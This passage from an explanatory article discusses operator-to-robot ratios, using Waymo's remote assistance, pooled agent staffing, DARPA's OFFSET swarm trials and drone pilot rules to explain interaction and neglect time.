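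In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. A specialist team also handles collisions and talks to the police, which presumably takes much longer. A designer would have to weight these jobs by frequency, as *FleetScape* did, because even rare ones could take up much of the agents' time.

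Short interactions are useful only if they solve the problem. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Interaction time lasts until the robot is performing well again, so a quick but wrong answer does not end it.

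Neglect time is even harder to determine from outside the companies. All seven self-driving companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help from remote staff. McNamara argued that the number of requests would not be very informative, because Waymo's cars may send requests even when they can continue safely, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

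A car that asks a question and keeps driving normally has not fallen below its performance threshold, so it is reasonable to object to using the number of requests as a measure of neglect time. But unnecessary requests still lower fan-out if they take up an agent's time, as false alarms do. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it could probably make a much better estimate than anyone outside the company.

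Waymo's agents also work as a pool, unlike the single operator in the basic model. Each request goes to an available agent with the right training, and no agent watches particular cars. Suppose that 70 agents are busy 80% of the time and that requests arrive at random. If each agent had their own 43 cars, nearly 80% of requests would have to wait, compared with only about 5% if any agent could help any car. For the same waiting time, a pool can therefore look after more cars per person than one person working alone.

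### Swarms and group commands

The largest ratios of robots to operators come from swarms. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran field trials of mixed air and ground robots in its OFFSET programme. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes trials of one of the programme's systems at five urban training ranges over four years. A late trial tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres.

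An operator with 150 vehicles gives orders to groups, so the ratio does not mean that each vehicle can manage alone while the operator attends to the other 149. Suppose an order takes 20 seconds and directs 20 robots, which can then work alone for 80 seconds. One person can run five such groups, or 100 robots. Someone who knew only the ratio and the length of an order might use the basic equation to calculate a neglect time of 99 × 20 seconds, or 33 minutes, when the true figure is 80 seconds.

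Rules can also set a staffing ratio. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, notes that under civil rules for small drones, one person may not act as remote pilot for more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. A company without a waiver therefore needs one pilot for each drone in flight, however long its drones can fly unattended.

*GURU* also cites a 2023 study by Adams and colleagues of the OFFSET trials, which found that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, although the operator's measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.
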